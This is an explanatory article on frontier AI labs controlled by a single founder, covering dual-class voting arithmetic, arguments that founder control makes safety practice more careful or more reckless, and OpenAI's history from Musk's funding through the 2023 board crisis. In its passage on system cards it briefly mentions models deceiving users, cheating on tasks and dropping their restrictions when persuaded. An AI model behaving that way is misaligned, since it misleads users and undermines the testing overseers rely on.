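# Frontier AI labs controlled by a single founder, and what that control does to safety practice

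## What makes a lab founder-funded or founder-controlled

A frontier AI lab trains AI models close to the limit of what anyone can currently build. In most of these labs, the chief executive, the board, outside investors and sometimes a parent company or charity share the big decisions. In a few, one founder can make those decisions alone, including when to release a model and how much to test it first. The best-known example is Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Others are Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab run by Liang Wenfeng, who made his fortune with a hedge fund. Safe Superintelligence, run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is probably another.

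A lab is founder-funded if its capital comes mainly from its founder's own wealth or from a company the founder owns. It is founder-controlled if the founder can decide alone on releases, budgets and directors, whoever supplied the money. The difference matters for safety because the founder's money determines how long the lab can go without selling a product or persuading new investors, but whether anyone inside the company can overrule the founder depends on the founder's votes.

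A lab can be founder-funded, founder-controlled, both or neither. DeepSeek was both until June 2026, and Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that Liang's personal wealth had been its only source of capital. Thinking Machines Lab is founder-controlled but funded by others. Founders rarely fund a lab without controlling it, presumably because someone who supplies most of the capital can usually demand the votes as well. The nearest example is OpenAI in its first years, when it was a nonprofit that relied heavily on donations from Musk, one of its co-founders, while a board held the formal power. OpenAI today is neither founder-funded nor founder-controlled.

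| Lab | Founder in charge | Where the money comes from | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceXAI since July 2026) | Elon Musk | Outside investors and lenders; since February 2026 also its parent, SpaceX | Musk |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Venture capital | Probably Sutskever; the split of votes is not public |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | Venture capital | Murati |
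| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Liang alone until June 2026; mostly outside investors since then | Liang |

Of the four labs, only DeepSeek ever clearly fitted the popular description, and it no longer does. Its first outside round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Of the investors in that round, only the Chinese state's AI fund got votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. A second round in October 2026 raised another 105.5 billion yuan, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that Thinking Machines Lab took close to $2 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Accel, Conviction Partners and other investors. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 and then, according to OODA Loop, $2 billion more in a round led by the venture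 firm Greenoaks.

xAI ran partly on debt. When its parent, the rocket company SpaceX, prepared to sell shares to the public, more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds already had a destination, and Fortune (2026) listed the repayment of debt held by xAI's investors among the uses. Musk controls SpaceX, but a listed company's money belongs to all its shareholders, so a lab that SpaceX pays for is not simply spending Musk's own fortune.

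Meta is at most a borderline member of this group. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company, but its advertising business funds its AI work, so it doesn't need to win over investors before each new model. OpenAI falls outside the group because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its commercial arm, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation has this control without owning the largest stake. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts its stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, yet only the Foundation appoints the board.

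Anthropic is the hardest lab to classify. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a listing plan that gives the seven co-founders joint ownership of a single share with 50.1% of the vote, while a separate trust elects a majority of the directors. If most of the co-founders cannot agree, their share follows the split among public shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That is founder control, but no single co-founder can decide alone.

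### How a small stake becomes a majority

Founders usually keep control through a dual-class structure, in which outside investors buy ordinary shares with one vote each and the founders hold supervoting shares with several votes each. The arrangement used to be unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025, including 15 of 31 technology companies, had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

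Tern, a hypothetical lab, has 100 million shares. The founder owns 15 million, each with ten votes, and investors and staff own the other 85 million, each with one vote. The founder therefore has 15% of the equity but about 64% of the votes (150 million of 235 million).

More generally, suppose the founder holds a fraction *e* of the equity, all of it in stock with *k* votes per share, and everyone else has one vote per share. For every share in the company the founder has *ke* votes and the others have 1 − *e*, so the founder's part of the total is

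*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*).

The founder has a majority when *ke* is larger than 1 − *e*, which is the same as

*e* > 1 / (*k* + 1).

If every share carries one vote, a founder needs more than half the equity to hold a majority of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, about 9.1% of the equity is enough. With 100 votes per founder share, about 1% is enough.

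Meta's accounts can be used to check the formula against a real company. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2,196 million ordinary shares and 342 million supervoting shares with ten votes each. The supervoting shares are 13.5% of the total but, by the formula, carry 60.9% of the votes. In PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder resolution against the arrangement, the proposers put Zuckerberg's own voting power at a little over 61%.

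Extra votes per share also let a lab raise enormous sums from outside investors without its founder losing control. If Tern sells 50 million new ordinary shares, the founder's stake falls to 10%, but the founder still has 52.6% of the votes. Selling another 20 million shares would end that majority, leaving the founder with 8.8% of the equity and 49.2% of the votes. If the founder's shares carried 100 votes each, Tern could sell well over a billion new shares before the founder lost the majority.

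The formula assumes that the founder is the only holder of supervoting stock, but often several people hold it. Thinking Machines Lab's whole founding team was to get shares with 100 times the usual votes, according to Fortune (2025). Such a team can easily hold a majority of votes together even if no member holds one alone.

Stock exchanges call a listed company a controlled company when one holder has more than half the votes, and they exempt it from some governance rules. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors, and requires independent directors to oversee executive pay and the choice of new board members. A controlled company is exempt from these requirements but still needs an independent audit committee. SpaceX planned to use these exemptions, since Musk was to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration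 Statement* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek have no listed shares, so the exchanges' rules do not apply to them.

Shareholders control a company indirectly, by electing the directors, who appoint the chief executive, approve budgets and can in principle stop a release. A founder with a majority of the shares who dislikes a board decision can replace the directors, but that takes time and attracts attention. A weighted board vote is quicker, because the founder can outvote the directors without replacing them. Suppose Tern's charter gives the founder as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. With four other directors, the founder has five votes against their four. If investors add six more directors, the founder has eleven votes against ten. The founder keeps a majority however many directors are added, and selling new shares doesn't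 change this.

Palazzolo and Mascarenhas report in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that Murati has a vote of this kind. A venture investor told Fortune that few others would accept such terms, because they give the remaining directors no real say in major decisions, such as when to sell the company.

### The pressures on an ordinary lab

To see what a founder's money or votes might change, it helps to start from a lab that has neither. The people and deadlines that can push a lab to release sooner, or make it wait, form its pressure regime. For a lab that lives on venture capital the main ones are these:

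- Runway, which is how long the lab can operate before it needs new money. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a lab with little revenue has to keep going back to investors. A strong new model is the best thing it can show them, so a short runway is a reason to hurry. A founder with a large fortune can lengthen the runway. Extra votes cannot, except by making investors accept worse terms.
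- The investors' exit. Venture funds have to return money to their own backers, typically within about ten years, and for that they need a sale or a stock market listing. A founder with a majority can refuse to sell. DeepSeek's first outside investors even accepted a five-year lock-up, The Decoder reported. Lenders are another matter, since a debt falls due whoever holds the votes.
- Customers. They can switch to a competitor with a better model, which favours speed. Some large customers, banks and hospitals for example, also want evidence that a product is reliable before they buy it, and that favours testing.
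- Staff equity. Employees take part of their pay in shares and want those shares to rise. They can also leave. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, described how members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team returned to OpenAI within about a year of the lab's start. Murati's control of the board was no defence against that.
- Rivals. A competitor's release can make a lab's own unreleased model look old in a week. By the account of Yang and colleagues, it was a rival's model, Anthropic's Mythos, that drove DeepSeek to raise outside money. DeepSeek then had both a founder's fortune and a founder's control, and it still felt the competition.
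- Regulators and courts, which mostly push towards waiting. They can investigate, fine or ban a product after harm has occurred, and in some places demand information beforehand. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), harmful or illegal output from Grok appears among the risks to the business, and the company acknowledged that such complaints had already led to investigations and lawsuits.

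Investors can push a lab to move faster, but they can also slow it down. An investor who expects to hold shares for years has reason to fear a scandal or a lawsuit, and a director appointed by investors may be the only person with the standing to ask for a delay. A founder with enough votes is free of both the pressure to hurry and the pressure to wait.

### What outsiders can see of safety discipline

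Safety discipline means that a lab tests its models before release, publishes the results, keeps its own rules and corrects failures quickly. Good intentions are hard to observe, but each of these habits leaves some public evidence, much of it in two kinds of document.

A system card, or model card, is a document published with a model that describes how the lab tested it and what the lab found. A full card first covers dangerous abilities, including whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out long tasks without supervision. It then covers bad behaviour, such as deceiving users, cheating on tasks, or dropping its restrictions when someone tries to persuade it to. The better cards also explain how each test was run, include results from outside testers, and describe the safeguards the lab added afterwards. But a card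 can be just a few pages of benchmark scores with a paragraph on safety, so publishing one is weak evidence that a lab tested its model thoroughly.

A safety framework sets out in advance which test results would make the lab add safeguards, delay or stop. For example, one rule might be that if a model can give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon, the lab will not release it until specified filters work, and will protect the model's files against theft to a specified standard. A useful framework also names who runs the tests, who judges the results and who may change the rules. Who may change the rules is especially important in a founder-controlled lab, because the founder may be able to rewrite rules meant to constrain them.

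An outsider who has both the system card and the framework can compare dates and promises. If the system card appears on the day of release, the lab probably tested the model first. If it appears weeks later or never, people start using the model without any evidence about it. When the framework promises a certain test, readers can check whether the next card includes it. For failures, the most useful facts are how long the lab took to respond after the first public reports and whether the same failure came back.

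These signs favour some labs over others. A lab that tests carefully but publishes nothing looks the same from outside as one that did not test. A lab with a vague framework can easily comply with it. Labs that release a model's weights, the numerical files that anyone can then download and run, cannot recall the model, so for them testing before release matters more and quick correction matters less. A lab with no product on the market has no release to document.

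## The arguments that founder control makes a lab safer or more reckless

Lawyers and economists argued about founder control long before AI labs existed. Its supporters want to shield visionary founders from short-term pressure, according to Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), while governance watchdogs fiercely criticise the share structures that do this. At a frontier lab, the same disagreement is about unilateral caution, which means delaying or withholding a model when competitors do not.

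### The argument for safety

The argument that founder control makes a lab safer goes roughly like this:

1. Making a model safe sometimes means releasing it late or not at all, which costs the lab money.
2. Investors who dislike that cost can replace an ordinary chief executive or sell the company. They can do neither against a founder who holds most of the votes.
3. A founder who is safe from investors will accept the delay when a model is dangerous.
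4. So a founder-controlled lab is safer than an ordinary one.

Hardly anyone disputes that delay is expensive. The best defence of the claim about investors comes from the law professors Goshen and Hamdani. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, they asked why founders insist on control when they could work as hired managers and spread their money over many companies. They answer that founders often sincerely believe their plan will beat the market but cannot prove it to outsiders. They call the value a founder sees in such a plan "idiosyncratic vision". When the product is late, investors cannot tell whether the founder has hit a temporary obstacle or has failed and is hiding it. They may reasonably suspect failure and close a good business, and control protects the founder against that.

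Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first company wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design first, and they shut the company down. The investors in his second company replaced him after the same dispute. He kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the great successes of business history. But the second company's investors were not simply wrong, because Ford's replacement put his design into production under the name Cadillac, and that company succeeded too. Goshen and Hamdani say the story does not show that entrepreneurs are always right.

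This theory applies well to safety delays at AI labs. To an investor, a lab that holds back a model because the model deceives users in tests looks much like a lab that cannot get its model to work. The theory predicts that a founder with control can sustain such a delay for longer. It is less useful for predicting whether the founder will want to, because it covers only plans whose profits all shareholders would share in proportion to their stakes. A delay that raises later profits because customers trust the lab is one such plan. If the delay only protects strangers, shareholders gain nothing and the theory makes no prediction. Control also protects a founder who wants to release early and repair the damage afterwards.

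Votes alone give less protection than the argument assumes. Goshen and Hamdani point out that investors who pay in stages have a kind of control even if the founder makes every management decision, because they can refuse the next payment. Murati has a majority on the board of Thinking Machines Lab, but she cannot use it to make anyone fund another training run. A founder who pays for everything, as Liang did at DeepSeek until June 2026, can carry on while losing money and against all expert advice.

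A founder, on the other hand, needs only votes to refuse a sale. Refusing is weak evidence of principle, because founders may have other reasons to do it. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes how the Carroll family, which controlled Katy Industries, offered to buy out the other shareholders at $25.75 a share. A rival group offered $27.80 for all the shares. The family withdrew its offer and kept control, and the court declined to help the rival bidder. On that commentary's reading, the family valued its private benefits of control, meaning those a controlling owner does not share with other investors, such as influence or being first, at more than the price on offer. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab founder who turns down a buyer is protecting a safety promise or just likes running the lab.

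The argument for safety shows that a founder-controlled lab has more room to be careful, but its weakest step is assuming that a founder who can wait will choose to. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors had to weigh the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy, since most of its shareholders also own shares in many other companies. A Delaware court rejected this in 2024. According to commentary on the case, directors may still choose to avoid such harm, even if doing so reduces profit somewhat. Delaware law therefore lets a founder spend company money on caution but does not let shareholders insist on it.

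### The argument for recklessness

Critics of founder control start from the same freedom:

1. Whoever runs a lab will sometimes believe that a dangerous model is safe, or want to release it anyway.
2. At an ordinary lab, the directors or investors can stop the release. At a founder-controlled lab, nobody inside can.
3. The people who might talk the founder out of it depend on the founder's favour, so they soften their warnings or keep quiet.
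4. Promises of caution do not help, because the founder can revoke them alone.
5. So a founder-controlled lab releases dangerous models more often.

Davis (2026) wrote in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?* that "only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk." That differs from an ordinary company, but it matters for safety only if somebody at an ordinary lab would actually stop a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Who Can Say No?*, arguing that companies, investors and countries push each other along so that nobody is in a position to say no. If they are right, founder control makes little difference to safety, because the check it removes is mostly a formality at other labs.

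One of their proposals even counts in favour of founder control. They want a named person responsible for every consequential decision, because committees blur responsibility, and at a founder-controlled lab everyone knows who decided. But they also want each decision challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it going through, and a founder who can appoint that person can also dismiss them.

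The worry about advisers also applies to chief executives without extra votes. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) describes chief executives whose reputation gives them great power over their boards, however much formal say they have in choosing directors. A famous founder with ordinary shares may therefore face a board as deferential as a controlling founder's. But that board can dismiss the founder if it loses faith, while directors who lose faith in a controlling founder can do little except resign.

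When a founder promises that the lab will test every model before release, usually only the founder can enforce that promise. Writing it into the company's charter may not help much. According to *AI Governance*, by the venture firm Variant, no court has held a public benefit corporation (a company with a social purpose in its charter) to its mission in the fifteen years since the first law on such companies. The missions are usually too vague to break, only shareholders above a certain size can sue, and they can win an order to change course but no money. Variant suggests writing missions that a court could measure, such as a rule that the lab deploys frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. That would help at most labs, but a founder with enough votes to amend the charter can remove the rule.

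A public promise can still constrain a founder somewhat, because breaking it may drive away staff and customers, and some founders care about keeping their word. Safe Superintelligence's founding promise to sell nothing before it has built a safe superintelligence depends largely on its founder caring in this way. A founder with control can keep such a promise despite financial pressure, but can also drop it when there is none.

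### How the case for control changes with time

Two other law professors, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the benefits of founder control shrink over the years, as the founder's advantage in knowledge wears away, while the drawbacks of being unable to remove the founder grow. Their remedy, according to the National Law Review, is for the founder's extra votes to expire seven to fifteen years after the stock market listing. SpaceX's plan had no expiry date for such votes.

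In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) apply this reasoning to SpaceX. Musk is 54, and they ask whether investors can be sure that he will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. If he died, control would presumably pass to heirs or trustees whom the prospectus does not name. He can also spend as much time as he likes on other things, and he can sell most of his shares without losing control.

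For an AI lab, this theory predicts that founder control works best in the early years, when the founder understands the technology better than any investor does, and works less well after that. The decline might be quick, since knowledge of AI goes out of date in much less than seven years, although a founder who stays close to the research can keep up. However, Bebchuk and Kastiel are concerned with losses to shareholders, and a tired founder who runs a slow lab would disappoint investors without putting the public in danger.

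### A delay in numbers

A simple example with invented numbers shows how both arguments can be right about different founders. A lab has a model ready for release, and three more months of testing would avert a 2% chance of an accident that does $50 billion in harm. The delay prevents an expected $1 billion in harm (0.02 × $50 billion). The lab would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, so the delay saves the lab an expected $100 million.

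Waiting costs an ordinary lab $200 million. It loses $80 million in sales and $120 million in the next funding round, where investors who have seen no new model offer worse terms. The two founders in the table each own their whole lab and fund it themselves, so they don't need a funding round. The second founder also values being first at $150 million, a private benefit of control.

| Who decides | Lost sales | Worse funding terms | Value of being first | Total cost of waiting | Saving to the lab | Decision |
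|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lab | $80m | $120m | none | $200m | $100m | Release |
| Founder free of fundraising pressure | $80m | none | none | $80m | $100m | Wait |
| Founder who also wants to be first | $80m | none | $150m | $230m | $100m | Release |

Since the delay prevents $1 billion in harm, society would want all three to wait. More generally, a lab waits when

*sH* > *c* + *b*,

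where *H* is the expected harm that the delay prevents, *s* is the share of it that the lab bears, *c* is what waiting costs the lab in money, and *b* is what the person in charge would personally give up by waiting. A founder's fortune lowers *c*. A founder's votes determine whose *b* counts, and for a founder who would hate to hurt anyone, *b* can be negative. Neither the fortune nor the votes change *s*. To make the ordinary lab wait, *s* would have to rise from 10% to more than 20%, for instance through stricter liability law.

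*Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) gives a reason to think that founder control will not raise *s* by itself. In one example, a company is worth $110 if it pollutes and $100 if it cuts back, and the pollution costs other listed companies $12. Someone who owns a slice of every company prefers the cutback, because the polluter gains $10 from polluting but the others lose $12, while someone whose whole fortune is in the polluter prefers the pollution. The paper reports that 24 people who control large technology companies had, on average, 65% of their wealth in the company they controlled. For the controllers of Facebook and Amazon, it was over 90%.

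Supervoting shares could in principle help here, because they let a founder sell stock, diversify and still keep control, but Dharmapala and Khanna found that founders mostly don't do this. A founder's majority may even make things slightly worse, since it takes influence away from index funds, which own a little of everything and so have some reason to care about damage elsewhere. Even an owner with shares in every listed company would lose money from harm to people only if that harm lowered share prices.

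Selling shares creates a different problem, the one that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel. Suppose a founder values being first at only $5 million, and waiting still costs the lab $80 million and saves it $100 million. The delay then gains the shareholders $20 million in total. Epstein, in *Public Company, Private Control*, puts Musk's stake in SpaceX at 42.5% of the equity. A founder with that stake would get $8.5 million of the gain and would wait. A founder who sold down to 10% would get only $2 million, less than the value of being first, and would release the model. With ten votes per share, the founder would still have a majority.

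Founder control may therefore widen the spread of outcomes more than it moves the average. Labs without a controlling founder raise money from similar investors and involve several people in decisions, so their decisions should be fairly alike. Founders differ more from one another, and nobody corrects for those differences when a founder has control. The average could also shift, probably toward release, because people who start frontier labs tend to be optimists who want to be first. Finance researchers have partly measured how much founders differ from boards in other industries.

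A wider spread in caution among labs is a problem even if the average stays the same, because one careless lab can cause a disaster that another lab's extra caution does not undo.

### Rivals and staff still press on a founder

One objection to the arguments so far is that competition limits what any founder can do, even one who controls a lab. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Rosenbacke and colleagues read the labs' statements as an admission that each company can slow itself but none can slow the others. Musk's votes at SpaceX, for example, give him no say over what OpenAI or Anthropic releases. A lab that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

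In the example, a rival's launch might raise the sales lost by waiting from $80 million to $110 million. Even the founder free of fundraising pressure would then release the model, because waiting would cost more than the $100 million it saves. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay also protects fewer people.

Staff also pressure a founder, sometimes to be more cautious. A few days before Amodei's statement, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Other employees may leave because a lab releases too little.

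The reply is that rivals and staff can put pressure on a controlling founder but cannot overrule one. An ordinary chief executive who loses customers to a competitor may also lose the job. A controlling founder can accept the loss and keep testing, or can let the worried researchers go and release the model. Competition therefore reduces the difference between founder-controlled labs and the rest but does not eliminate it. It also affects founders differently. One who badly wants to be first will feel a rival's launch more than most investors would, while one with no product to sell and several years of funding can ignore it.

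## OpenAI, 2015 to 2023: dependence on one donor, then control by a board

OpenAI was the first frontier lab to depend on one rich founder, Elon Musk. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit without shares, so Musk's donations gave him no extra votes. His influence came from the lab's need for his money. In 2017 he tried to use that influence to gain formal control, failed, and stopped most of his donations. In 2023 OpenAI's board, which had formal control but no fortune to fund the lab, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

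### The pledge and the payments

Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, first planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound "hopeless" and suggested announcing $1 billion, writing in an email, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI (2024), which published the email, reports that the nonprofit received a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If these donations came to about $135 million, Musk's offer, taken literally, would have cost him roughly another $865 million.

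Musk himself has given different figures for his donations to OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote on X that he had donated $100 million. Under oath in April 2026, he said that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and had also contributed his reputation and ideas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Part of the money came as quarterly payments of $5 million, which lasted about a year according to Courthouse News, and part as office rent.

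Even so, Musk was probably supplying more than half of the lab's funding when the quarrel began. VCPost's *Judge Rules Elon Musk Can Take OpenAI Lawsuit Against Sam Altman* (2026) reported that he claimed to have supplied about 60% of the initial funding, and in Brockman's notes from November 2017 he complains that his share of the cash contributions has grown to 70%. His share is a third at most in OpenAI's totals, presumably because other donors kept giving after he stopped.

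Musk also pressed the lab to hurry, writing in February 2016 that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. He kept comparing it with Google's lab DeepMind. Before the launch, Altman had proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk told jurors in 2026 that worry about AI safety was one reason for making OpenAI a nonprofit, but in the published emails he writes mostly about falling behind. The emails are weak evidence of his priorities, since OpenAI (2024) chose which ones to publish while he was suing it.

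### The quarrel over control

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and found that progress depended on much larger experiments. In July Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, asked for 5,000 graphics chips in place of the lab's 600. He expected this to cost at most $18 million over the next year, which Musk's quarterly payments could have covered. But he also wrote that spending would have to grow exponentially, and that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might take up to $10 billion in hardware. By November Brockman thought the lab might need as much as $150 million for 2018 alone.

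That summer, Musk and the others agreed that a nonprofit probably could not raise such sums. In August, the Dota program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step, forming a company that could take investors' money.

They negotiated for about six weeks. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the company. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50% to 60%. In an email of 13 September he asked for the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would together appoint three. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company," he wrote, "but this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow as investors joined, which would reduce his four seats from 57% of a board of seven to a third of a board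 of twelve or a quarter of a board of sixteen.

However, under the same proposal a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two members of a seven-person board could block an eighth. Musk's appointees could therefore have preserved their majority for as long as he wanted, whatever he intended in September 2017.

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They pointed out that he feared an AI dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and argued that it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to"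 when they could build a different one. The main strength of this objection is that it does not depend on Musk having bad intentions. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

They also admitted that they had kept quiet until then because they were afraid of losing Musk as a partner, and because the equity on offer had made them less inclined to argue about control. That fits the critics' claim that people who depend on a founder soften their warnings, though it is only one case and they did eventually speak up. Musk's reply showed why people hesitate. Nine minutes after their email, he wrote that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they made a firm commitment to stay, and that otherwise he was a fool providing free money for their startup.

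During the dispute Musk withheld funding, and by OpenAI's account LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Musk still paid the lab's office rent through 2020, according to California Insider. In early October, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever the terms of a commitment, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) lists as two more board seats for Musk, a promise not to quit for some time, and a non-solicitation agreement. Musk was now using his money to bargain for votes in a nonprofit that had no shares to buy, but Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to the terms.

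Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion. The staff did not want to work there. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to an earlier idea of buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximize returns for its shareholders and OpenAI had a different mission. In early February 2018 Musk forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called the idea "exactly right". He left later that month, telling the staff to pursue their own plan for raising billions while he worked on AI at Tesla.

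### From a donor to investors

OpenAI could keep operating after Musk left. In December 2018 Altman told him that it had enough money for about two years, even with fast growth. Musk answered that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that would be governed by the nonprofit's board and would cap investors' returns. Microsoft invested that year. In a 2022 message, Altman told Musk that the arrangement "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". On paper, then, the directors could wipe out the investors for the public's benefit. Musk's only comment on the 2019 announcement was to ask OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new arm. OpenAI says it offered him equity several times and he declined.

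Musk and the others had agreed on a for-profit before they fell out, so losing its donor does not by itself explain why OpenAI turned to investors. Musk also seems unlikely to have paid for everything even if they had stayed friends. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Zilis apparently takes it for granted that Musk would not risk his own fortune on OpenAI, because he was saving it for Mars. The quarrel mainly decided who would control the company that took the investors' money.

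### Two stories and a lawsuit

OpenAI says it refused to let one man control AGI. It says Musk wanted a for-profit as much as anyone, left when he could not run it, and sued after founding a competitor, xAI. Notes from a call in September 2017 support the claim that he wanted a for-profit. Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp", both of which are companies with shareholders. His lawyers later quoted the part of that sentence about philanthropy.

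Musk says that OpenAI's managers took a charity for themselves. He told jurors that he had meant his majority to shrink quickly, and that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed". Brockman's private journal gives him some support. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI replies that this was why Brockman and Sutskever never made the promise. That is a fair reading, but Brockman also expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. His co-founders were therefore not entirely open with him, although Musk was not defending the nonprofit form in 2017.

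Musk sued in 2024. Before the trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that he could not enforce any charitable promise, partly because he had not made the cash donations himself. The Republic reported that most of the money had passed through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants. OpenAI added that even a direct donor would have had no right to sue. If that is correct, a donor to a nonprofit lab has very little power over money already given and can only threaten to withhold the next payment.

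In February 2025 he and a group of investors also offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's operating assets (Fortune, 2025), and Altman turned them down. OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its business.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found enough evidence of broken assurances to send Musk's case to a jury, and the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Musk sought as much as $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem.

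On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew of the for-profit plans years before he sued. According to The Decoder (2026), which cited the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so they never decided whether anyone had broken a promise to him. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would face serious difficulties, according to To Vima's *OpenAI Defeats Musk in Lawsuit, Clearing IPO Path*. No appeals court appears to have ruled since.

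### November 2023: a board without money

By 2023 OpenAI had roughly the structure that Sutskever and Brockman had asked for, in which no individual had absolute control. The nonprofit's board governed the company, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. Altman ran the lab and was a director but, as he had told Musk in 2022, had never held equity. A majority of the directors could dismiss him, and no shareholder could stop them.

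Four of OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. They said publicly that he had been "not consistently candid" with the board, and Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI gave no details. Sutskever, later of Safe Superintelligence, was one of the four, and Murati, later of Thinking Machines Lab, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from OpenAI the same day.

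Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. By then, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Loyalty to Altman was one motive, but many employees also owned equity, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 22 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

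In 2017, Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. In 2023, the employees' threat to leave proved stronger than the board's votes. The threat was credible because nearly all of them made it together and Microsoft had the money and computers to put them all back to work. The board's power to cancel equity for the sake of safety was little help against employees who could take their skills elsewhere.

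The episode is evidence that a board cannot rely on its legal authority alone, especially when the employees' wealth depends on the company's growth. It is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous release, because the directors never publicly tied the dismissal to a particular model. They also told the staff very little. If they had described a specific danger, more employees might have sided with them, and some might have refused to rebuild the same model at Microsoft.

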